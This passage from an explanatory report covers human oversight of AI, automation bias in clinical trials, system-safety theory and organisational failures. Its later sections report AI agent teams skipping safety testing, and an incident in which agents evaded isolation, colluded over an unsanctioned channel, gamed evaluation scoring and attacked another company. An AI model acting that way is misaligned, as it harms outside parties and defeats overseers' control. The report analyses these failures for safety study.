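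Some outputs are much easier to check than others. During a colonoscopy, software can draw a box around a possible growth, and the doctor only has to look at that spot. A doctor checking a language model's diagnosis of a complicated illness may have to work through the whole case again. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the explanation directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that users defer more when an output is harder to verify.

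In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,784 online workers that varied, among other things, how much work it took to reject an AI-extracted figure. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. Half the workers could reject a figure with one click, while the others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures and let more errors through.

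The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence of automation bias. It does not mention that the workers with the extra task were slightly more accurate overall, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent, because they rejected fewer correct figures. This difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for workers' characteristics. The extra task changed the kind of mistakes workers made more than the number. That could still increase risk where a missed error does more damage than an unnecessary correction, as with a drug dose.

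The type of error made a bigger difference. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to see. A reviewer who reliably catches typing mistakes may therefore give managers false confidence about errors that take expert knowledge to spot.

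### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As a system improves, its remaining errors become harder for people to catch. One reason is that people pay less attention when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Another is that a larger share of their objections are mistaken when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer objects to 90 per cent of wrong outputs and, by mistake, to 5 per cent of correct ones. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer will raise 90 justified objections and 45 mistaken ones. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer will raise about 55 mistaken objections for each justified one.

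A reviewer in the second situation soon learns that the machine is usually right when they disagree. Deferring to it is then sensible in most cases, but a reviewer who defers out of habit will miss the one dangerous error. Most experiments cannot measure this effect because their participants see errors so often. In Beck and colleagues' study, four of the seven figures used to score the workers were wrong. Frequent errors may put participants on their guard, so reviewers in everyday work may catch an even smaller share of errors.

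The errors that remain may also be the hardest. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI does best on common conditions that are well represented in its training data. If a hospital automates those, its doctors will have fewer routine cases to practice on and will have to judge the rare and atypical ones.

### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a system does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. She called this an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It adds that people who learn a job with an agent may never develop the skills needed to correct it.

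The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it a 6 per cent drop.

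The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have paid less attention because they had come to expect prompts. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, since nobody assigned them at random. Three months is too short to show whether the decline lasts.

Most trials of algorithmic assistance are poorly suited to detecting how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring several effects separately. The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when people first receive assistance. The habituation effect is the further change once they are used to it, and the two add up to the overall effect. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the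 assistance with people who never had it.

For example, a tool might raise the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points on the first day but by only 4 points after a year, because staff check less carefully. The habituation effect would be minus 6 points. A one-day trial would show only the 10-point gain. If staff then did 5 points worse during a computer failure than colleagues who had never used the tool, the skilling effect would be minus 5 points.

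### When advice helps doctors and when it hurts them

One trial showed that an accurate model does not necessarily make its users more accurate. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written descriptions of complex cases. Some could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and the others had only those sources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

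Later trials with newer models have had better results. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports a trial in which 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands worked through standard cases with or without GPT-4o. Access to the model improved performance by 18 per cent in Kenya, 10.7 per cent in Indonesia and 7.2 per cent in the Netherlands, and narrowed the gap between the Kenyan and Dutch physicians. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. The doctors without the assistant had no reference sources, so the comparison favours the AI.

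In some trials, AI has helped physicians finish cases faster but not diagnose more accurately. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes one such trial, which tested a language model cleared by European regulators.

Wrong advice from an AI system can considerably worsen its users' judgment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given error-free recommendations. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the physicians given flawed recommendations averaged about 62 per cent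 on the three cases with them.

Participants did not have to read or follow this advice, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of them in both groups consulted the model. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The medical education review cites a study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison and found that incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the level people reached alone.

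These results are compatible, because the effect of assistance depends on how often the advice is right. If p is the share of cases in which it is right, a is users' accuracy in those cases, and b is their accuracy when it is wrong, then

accuracy with AI = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose doctors diagnose 75 per cent of patients correctly on their own, 90 per cent with correct advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time raises their accuracy to 85 per cent. If researchers plant errors in half the cases, the doctors' accuracy falls to 65 per cent. The model improves their diagnoses only if it is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

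An AI system can reduce errors on average and still harm particular patients. With the better model, wrong diagnoses fall from 250 to 150 per 1,000 patients. But doctors misdiagnose 60 of the 100 patients for whom the advice is wrong, and working alone they might have misdiagnosed only 25. About 35 people are worse off because their doctor consulted the AI. If they have the most dangerous illnesses, the overall risk could rise even though accuracy has improved.

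### Evidence from routine care

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and did 44 per cent less reading.

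The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, because a higher detection rate alone would not prove that the AI-supported readers missed fewer cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so screening with AI support was at least not clearly worse on this measure. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

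In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of automation bias in working hospitals. At two medical centres in western China, 2,069 patients each saw one of 111 specialists. About two thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which took their history and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations were 28.7 per cent shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own than for those who did not use it.

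Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish clinical notes that specialists wrote with a report from the chatbot from those they wrote without one. It did little better than chance, which suggests the specialists were not simply copying the chatbot. Their diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either.

This suggests that the specialists did not copy the reports wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught a dangerous mistake. The researchers did not plant any errors, and the reports rarely contradicted the specialists' notes. If the chatbot usually suggests what the specialist would have concluded anyway, the notes will look the same whether or not the specialist checked.

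Unlike participants in most experiments, the specialists could also question and examine a patient. A doctor who has only a written case and a model's opinion has few ways to discover that the opinion is wrong. An independent source of information makes the doctor less likely to err in the same cases as the model.

Expertise and familiarity with the task may matter too. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, while many of the other nine had used online workers with nothing at stake. The survey suggests that these workers had little reason to check carefully. These differences cannot fully explain automation bias, because many of the radiologists in the 2023 study followed wrong suggestions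 even though they were experts reading mammograms.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The evidence that training protects users from wrong AI advice is thin. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

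In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10 per cent. The bonus made no consistent difference, though a larger one might have worked. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical workers caught more of its errors but also rejected more correct figures. An employer who chose only sceptics as reviewers would therefore get more unnecessary corrections.

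Explanations are supposed to help people judge when a model is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 output on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

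The group with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. The gains from a single diagnosis without reasoning and from a list of five diagnoses were small enough to be due to chance. The list also seemed to encourage deference. When GPT-4's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists with the list followed it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes the options seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

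The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their data support this compared with the list, but not compared with the bare diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model about 30 per cent of the time in either format. Part of the benefit came from the model's own accuracy, which was 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave only an answer. When the researchers kept only the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant.

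Another remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which should keep their judgement independent at least until they decide whether to change their mind. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, accuracy was 82 per cent when the clinician answered first and 85 per cent when the AI did, compared with 75 per cent with conventional reference sources. Accuracy was similar in both orders, so the trial gives no reason to expect large gains from answering first. Spitzer and colleagues cite other research in which suggestions helped most when doctors saw them before forming a view.

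Those findings concern average accuracy, and the best order may differ when the aim is to catch rare, serious errors. Having the person answer first also gives an organisation a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them. If the AI is meant to give a second opinion, it also has to answer independently, because a language model that sees the doctor's diagnosis first may repeat it.

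### What effective oversight needs

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of some systems, but the person overseeing a system may still be unable to prevent harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, signing off on every decision does not reduce risk if the person signing never catches an error. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

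First, an overseer needs the authority to reject an output or stop the system, and must not expect to be punished for every disagreement that turns out to be mistaken. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. If doctors recorded why they accepted or rejected recommendations, they would at least have a defence, and the hospital could learn from disagreements.

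Overseers also need time to check the AI's output. The specialists in Tao and colleagues' trial spent an average of 15 seconds reading each chatbot report. That may be enough to get a summary before meeting the patient, but it is too short to verify a medical history. If an employer introduces AI to save time and then raises caseloads to match, staff have no time left for checking.

Even an attentive overseer may lack the information they need. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees alerts one patient at a time cannot easily notice this pattern. Gaube and colleagues therefore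 recommend several layers of oversight, with some people reviewing individual outputs and others monitoring results across many cases.

The last requirement is skill, which includes knowing both the task and the AI. The online workers who caught 31 per cent of the rule-based errors had the rules on their screens but little experience applying them. Skilled overseers also need to stay in practice, for example by regularly doing some cases without AI. The Polish colonoscopy results make this a reasonable precaution, though researchers have not yet shown how much unaided practice is enough.

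An organisation can test how well its overseers catch errors by planting known ones and counting how many they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar method called "reliance drills". Suppose reviewers catch 40 per cent of the planted errors when they see the AI's answer, but 70 per cent of equally difficult ones when they work without it. Seeing the answer then makes them worse at catching the AI's errors. The 40 per cent may also overstate how many errors they normally catch, because reviewers who know about the drills have a reason to be more suspicious than usual.

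## How organisations raise or lower the risk

An organisation can raise or lower the risk from an AI model without changing the model. For example, a pharmacist who checks an AI system's doses rarely decides how many patients to cover or whether the hospital should keep using the system. Managers decide those things, within budgets and rules set at higher levels.

### Safety as a control problem

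Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, in which a part breaks or a person makes a mistake and one event leads to the next. To prevent accidents, they make parts stronger and add backups. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, accepts that failures cause some accidents but starts from constraints, which are limits on a system's behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical plant's reactor. In Leveson's model, an accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint effectively, whether or not a part has failed.

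Enforcing a constraint requires a control loop, in which a controller (a person or software) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to update its model of the process's current state, called a process model, and chooses its next action based on that model. If the model is wrong, a competent controller can reason correctly from it and still do something dangerous.

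Managers and regulators are controllers too, so the loops form a hierarchy. In the heparin example, the constraint is that no patient receives more of the drug than is safe for their weight. A regulator decides what evidence a vendor needs before it can sell dosing software. The hospital's directors choose a product and decide how many pharmacists to employ. A ward manager writes the rota and the instructions, and a nurse and a pump control the infusion. Each level limits what the level below can do. Information has to travel back up through blood tests, incident reports and inspections, so that people at each level can find out whether their limits work.

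Suppose the pharmacists correct several overdoses a week but record none of them, because the form takes ten minutes. The directors see a year in which no overdose reached a patient, conclude that the software is reliable and cut the night pharmacist. Overdoses then start to reach patients at night. No component has failed, and the directors' decision was sensible given what they knew, but they had no feedback on how many overdoses the pharmacists were correcting.

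STPA, Leveson's method for finding such gaps in advance, has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work out what could make a controller take them. An action can be unsafe because it is the wrong one, is missing or mistimed, or stops too soon or goes on too long.

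Few scientific studies have compared STPA with older methods, as Leveson acknowledges. In one, at a fertiliser plant, an experienced team using a standard method recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. This shows that a thorough analysis can miss an important hazard, but one plant is weak evidence about which method is generally better.

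### An explosion in which the safeguards worked

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and warming its reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. When the liquid level in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as the designers intended, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working nearby.

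The protection devices all worked as designed. The operators made things worse by adding heat, because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. An investigator could easily record this as human error, but the operators had no training in starting up the plant, and their instructions came from other operators who lacked the experience to write them. No safety engineer had reviewed the instructions.

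Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites. Government inspectors, who were short of resources, mostly checked that written procedures existed and made only a few spot checks on whether staff followed them.

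A better relief valve might have prevented this explosion, but a rule against using a changed catalyst before testing it could have prevented a wider range of accidents, including some at other plants. Leveson argues for giving priority to management weaknesses because the same ones contribute to many different accidents.

Unlike most engineers, Leveson also defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by probability. This helps when nobody has credible failure rates, as with new software. But a hospital cannot use this definition to check whether it meets a limit of one serious bleed per 50,000 recommendations, or to work out how much safer it would be with a second pharmacist.

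*The Missing Variable* tries to combine the two approaches. It multiplies the usual list of accident scenarios by a factor for how well the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n.

Socio-technical alignment (STA) can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher value increases it. The paper proposes estimating STA from factors such as how transparent the AI is, how well trained its operators are and how strong the safety culture is, but gives no formula for combining them.

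The equation is a useful reminder to assess the organisation, but it would be hard to use for setting limits. In the equation, even the worst organisation can have only twice the risk of an adequately run one, whereas the small clinic without a pharmacist had twenty times the hospital's rate of injury. An analyst might also count the same weakness twice, once in the likelihood of a scenario and again in STA. When the effect of the missing pharmacist is known, it is clearer to include it directly in the calculation and use Leveson's analysis to look for effects that nobody has measured.

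### Dobbe's application to AI

Dobbe applies Leveson's model to AI by asking whether the people and software in control of a process have a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to change what happens, a way to observe the results, and an adequate model of the process. A person who supervises an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves. A reviewer who can reject a recommendation but never learns what happened to the patient lacks a way to observe the results.

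This approach also changes how investigators treat the person closest to an accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, who was able to brake, was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's conduct as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little to address complacency. Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that usually works, and people predictably stop paying attention in such jobs.

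Kroll and colleagues use the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. They warn that hospitals may blame a nurse in this way for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice. Blaming the nurse is also bad for safety, because colleagues who fear punishment will report fewer mistakes and managers will lose the feedback they need.

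*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticised the first full International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published the previous month. The report defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and its definition of a system included filters and user interfaces but not users. Dobbe objects that this confuses a reliable component with a safe system, since pilots can fly safely even when weather predictions are imperfect.

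Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can set safety requirements for a system without knowing how it will be used. This follows if "safe" means safe for every use, but it does not rule out a general-purpose model being acceptably safe in a particular hospital that has specified the task and the checks. Dobbe's more moderate practical advice is that organisations in safety-critical settings should consider simpler, specialised models that engineers can analyse more easily.

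The criticism is also partly about emphasis. Dobbe acknowledges that the 2025 report recommended system safety approaches, though not in its executive summary. The 2026 edition does consider users, as it discusses automation bias and drills that test how far people rely on AI.

Researchers have begun to apply Leveson's methods to AI developers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a generic company that uses its most advanced models internally. These models may be able to change the company's code and even their own training and evaluation. The description of the company is based on public documents and simplifying assumptions, so the analysis can illustrate gaps to look for but cannot show whether a real company has them.

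### The 737 MAX and the habits behind it

Controls were missing at several levels in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX. Under pressure from competitors, Boeing updated the 737 with new engines, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

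The sensor readings were wrong, but the software responded to them as Boeing had designed it to. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, so the pilots in the first crash did not know it existed and had no accurate understanding of what the aircraft was doing. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure had led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new software. Boeing's argument to the regulator relied on the software's record in a military tanker. Replacing the sensor would have corrected only one of these weaknesses.

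Kroll and colleagues identify several organisational habits that recur in disasters like the 1986 explosion of the Challenger space shuttle. An organisation may misjudge risk because each team has only part of the relevant information. Some engineers knew that cold weather made Challenger's rubber seals dangerous and advised against launching, but their warnings did not stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to let people object and also agree beforehand which objections will stop a launch.

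Incentives can also lead people to change the measurement when they dislike the result. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in an internal test that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank then changed a central assumption in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run by depositors, and it collapsed. An AI company could similarly redefine a failed safety test just before a product launch.

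Symbolic compliance means adopting the outward signs of safety work without reducing the risk. A company might publish long documents about its model that nobody consults when deciding whether to release it, or appoint an official critic who has no access to information and no influence. Documents can still help when people use them to make decisions. Whether a particular form of documentation reduces harm is an empirical question, as Kroll and colleagues point out, and developers often assume the answer.

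Traceability is the ability to connect a system's behaviour to the decisions and requirements behind it. Software developers have an automatic history of every change to their code, but they often record the reasons poorly or not at all. If the hospital's dosing model starts recommending higher doses after an update, the code history may show what changed without showing who accepted the higher doses or on what evidence. An investigator would struggle to tell whether the change was a mistake or a deliberate choice, and the next team could repeat a mistake.

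These lessons come mostly from cases of disaster, which leave out the many organisations that rush their work or discourage bad news but never have a major accident. These cases can show how such habits contribute to accidents, but not how much they raise the probability of one.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a practice that makes it easier to be cautious. Teams that run large websites often set an "error budget", an amount of failure they agree in advance to accept. If the target is for a service to work 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up the budget, the team can delay new features without having to argue for the delay again. Executives can usually overrule the team, but the practice is designed to make that difficult. A hospital could adopt a similar rule for its dosing software and pause updates after a set number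 of serious errors. It would need a much stricter limit, though, because an injury does more lasting damage than a brief website outage.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Public offices can cause severe harm with models used only for administrative work. In the Netherlands, parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the administration used a risk-classification model to select applications for closer checks. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but had no information on why the model had selected them. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether applicants held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was discriminatory and unlawful.

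The debts came from how officials and courts applied the law, not from a high score in itself. If parents could not account for part of their childcare costs, the administration could demand repayment of the whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

The administration wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, according to Dobbe. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe also reports forced divorces and suicides. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the administration, ministers, parliament and the courts had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

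Dobbe says that AI systems played a central role. The model helped decide whom officials investigated, and it exposed people without Dutch nationality to more scrutiny. But officials also found families in other ways. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that officials had stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. Neither the suspicion of a whole group nor the all-or-nothing rule depended on a model.

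An invented calculation helps to separate the effects of the model from those of the policy. Suppose that each family receives €10,000 a year, and that half of the families officials check cannot document €1,000 of it. A neutral model selects 20 of every 1,000 families. A biased one selects 40 of every 1,000 families in a minority group. The minority's total debts, per 1,000 families, would be:

| | Repay only the undocumented €1,000 | Repay the full €10,000 |
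|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Biased model | €20,000 | €200,000 |

Removing the bias would halve the minority's debts, but changing the repayment rule would cut them by 90 per cent. With a neutral model and the harsh rule, ten in every 1,000 families would still owe €10,000 each over a €1,000 gap in their records. These figures illustrate how the two causes multiply, but the real proportions may have been different. They also exclude the harm of discrimination, which would have been wrong even if every family had repaid only what it owed.

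The missing controls correspond to Dobbe's four conditions. The goal was to recover money and catch fraud, with no effective constraint against ruining an innocent family. The model used nationality as an input, which it should not have. It did not adequately account for what a wrong accusation would do to a household, and the officials did not adequately understand this either. For years, the courts did not give parents who objected a quick and fair way to correct the decision.

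In 2017 one of the administration's own lawyers advised it to compensate parents in the childminding case, but managers did not follow the advice. A more accurate model would not have fixed that management failure. The administration could have limited the damage by recovering only the undocumented amount, requiring evidence about each family before stopping payments, and testing whether the model selected some nationalities more often than others.

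### When the organisation consists of AI agents

Developers now build teams of AI agents that divide up a task, and these teams can have organisational problems of their own. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically, although each model had the same training in both arrangements.

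Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the software on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. Catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 of the patients with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average would be $1,445 even if everyone else was discharged. The agents therefore had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

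In some runs, a single agent built the software. In others, a project-manager agent split the work among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer could not have predicted the danger on one task from the result on the other, or from how capable the model was.

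The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they discovered that it would miss patients. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and attempted a fix.

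This is good evidence that the behaviours matter, though a statistical adjustment cannot prove that they caused the gap. Another model classified the behaviours from transcripts. It had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its classifications, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

The researchers tried a group chat, had agents review one another's work, and told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, but none of these remedies worked reliably. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document specifying what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Appointing a safety lead without the document helped on the sepsis task with three of the five models. Adding the document seems to have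 made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

This result fits Leveson's view that a controller needs both responsibility and authority. The safety lead had the job of checking the whole system and could act on what it found, whereas telling all eight coders that they were responsible did not ensure that anyone made that check. In a third setting, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with the model that showed the clearest gap.

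Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and on the two software tasks they deliberately set goals that no team could meet at the same time. Teams might do better on tasks without conflicting goals. Even so, the sepsis results are a strong reason to test a team of agents as a team, because a hospital that tested only the single agent would have greatly underestimated how many patients the team's software would miss.

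### Whether the risk lies in the system or in the AI

Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when those questions distract from how components interact in real systems. The Dutch case supports their view, since a better model would have left most of what caused the harm in place. A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a harder test of that view.

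The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unsanctioned channel. They also worked together for days on ways to cheat the evaluation's scoring.

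On one reading, this was a failure of OpenAI's controls. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) notes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring during the evaluations and was using models that were less likely to refuse cyber tasks. The agents were too weakly isolated from each other and from the outside world. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another. In Leveson's terms, the company had removed the feedback that would have shown it that a constraint was failing.

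The other reading puts more weight on the agents' behaviour. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and an ordinary program does not look for a way out just because its isolation is weak. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack. Agents that kept to their task, or raised an alarm, could have worked under the same weak controls without breaking into anything.

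The readings are compatible, because the break-in probably required both the weak controls and the agents' conduct. They also overlap, because a decision by the company may partly explain how the agents behaved. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes the agents were willing to defer to one another partly because it had trained them to work under other agents. Anderson calls some of these conclusions speculative, since many details were still unclear in August 2026. For instance, the agents that found the message board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, in which case their peers influenced them less than it appears.

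The incident is consistent with the claim that people can judge safety only by looking at the whole system, since the same agents would have posed less risk to Hugging Face behind better isolation. But it counts against treating risk from AI as the wrong question. In Leveson's model, an agent that chooses its own actions is a controller, so an analyst has to ask what it might try to do, just as an investigator asks why an operator added heat. Strong isolation is the more dependable safeguard during a test because it does not require anyone to predict the agents' behaviour. Once agents need real access to do useful work, isolation can protect less, so safety depends more on how they behave.

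Working out how much each cause contributed would take better evidence than outsiders usually get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

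## How an acceptable system drifts toward danger

An AI system that was acceptably safe when a hospital or public office approved it can become dangerous even if nobody decides to take a bigger risk. Staff may shorten a check that rarely finds anything, or start using the system for a job that nobody tested it on. Safety researchers call this gradual rise in risk "drift."

The most influential account of drift comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he cites court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. He argues that pressure to cut costs had been moving the organisations toward an accident, rather than that independent failures happened to coincide.

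### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen pictures everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. If work crosses the first, the organisation fails economically, and if it crosses the second, staff have more work than they can bear. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident. Inside the space, people have a lot of freedom in how they do a job, so they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules.

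Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move work toward the limit of acceptable performance. In the heparin example, a pharmacist might start by recalculating every dose, then recalculate only the high ones, and later only those that look odd. Each shortcut saves time and, on most days, does no harm.

Safety campaigns can counter this drift, but Rasmussen thought they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. Kroll and colleagues add that risk estimates often assume proper maintenance, which includes following procedures even when they seem unnecessary. Organisations tend to undervalue this work, so the real risk can rise above the estimate.

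Nobody knows exactly where the limit of acceptable performance lies, so people work to a perceived limit. Rasmussen's diagram shows an error margin between the perceived limit and the real one. The margin has to absorb mistakes about where the limit is and day-to-day variation in how people work.

### How accident-free years shrink the margin

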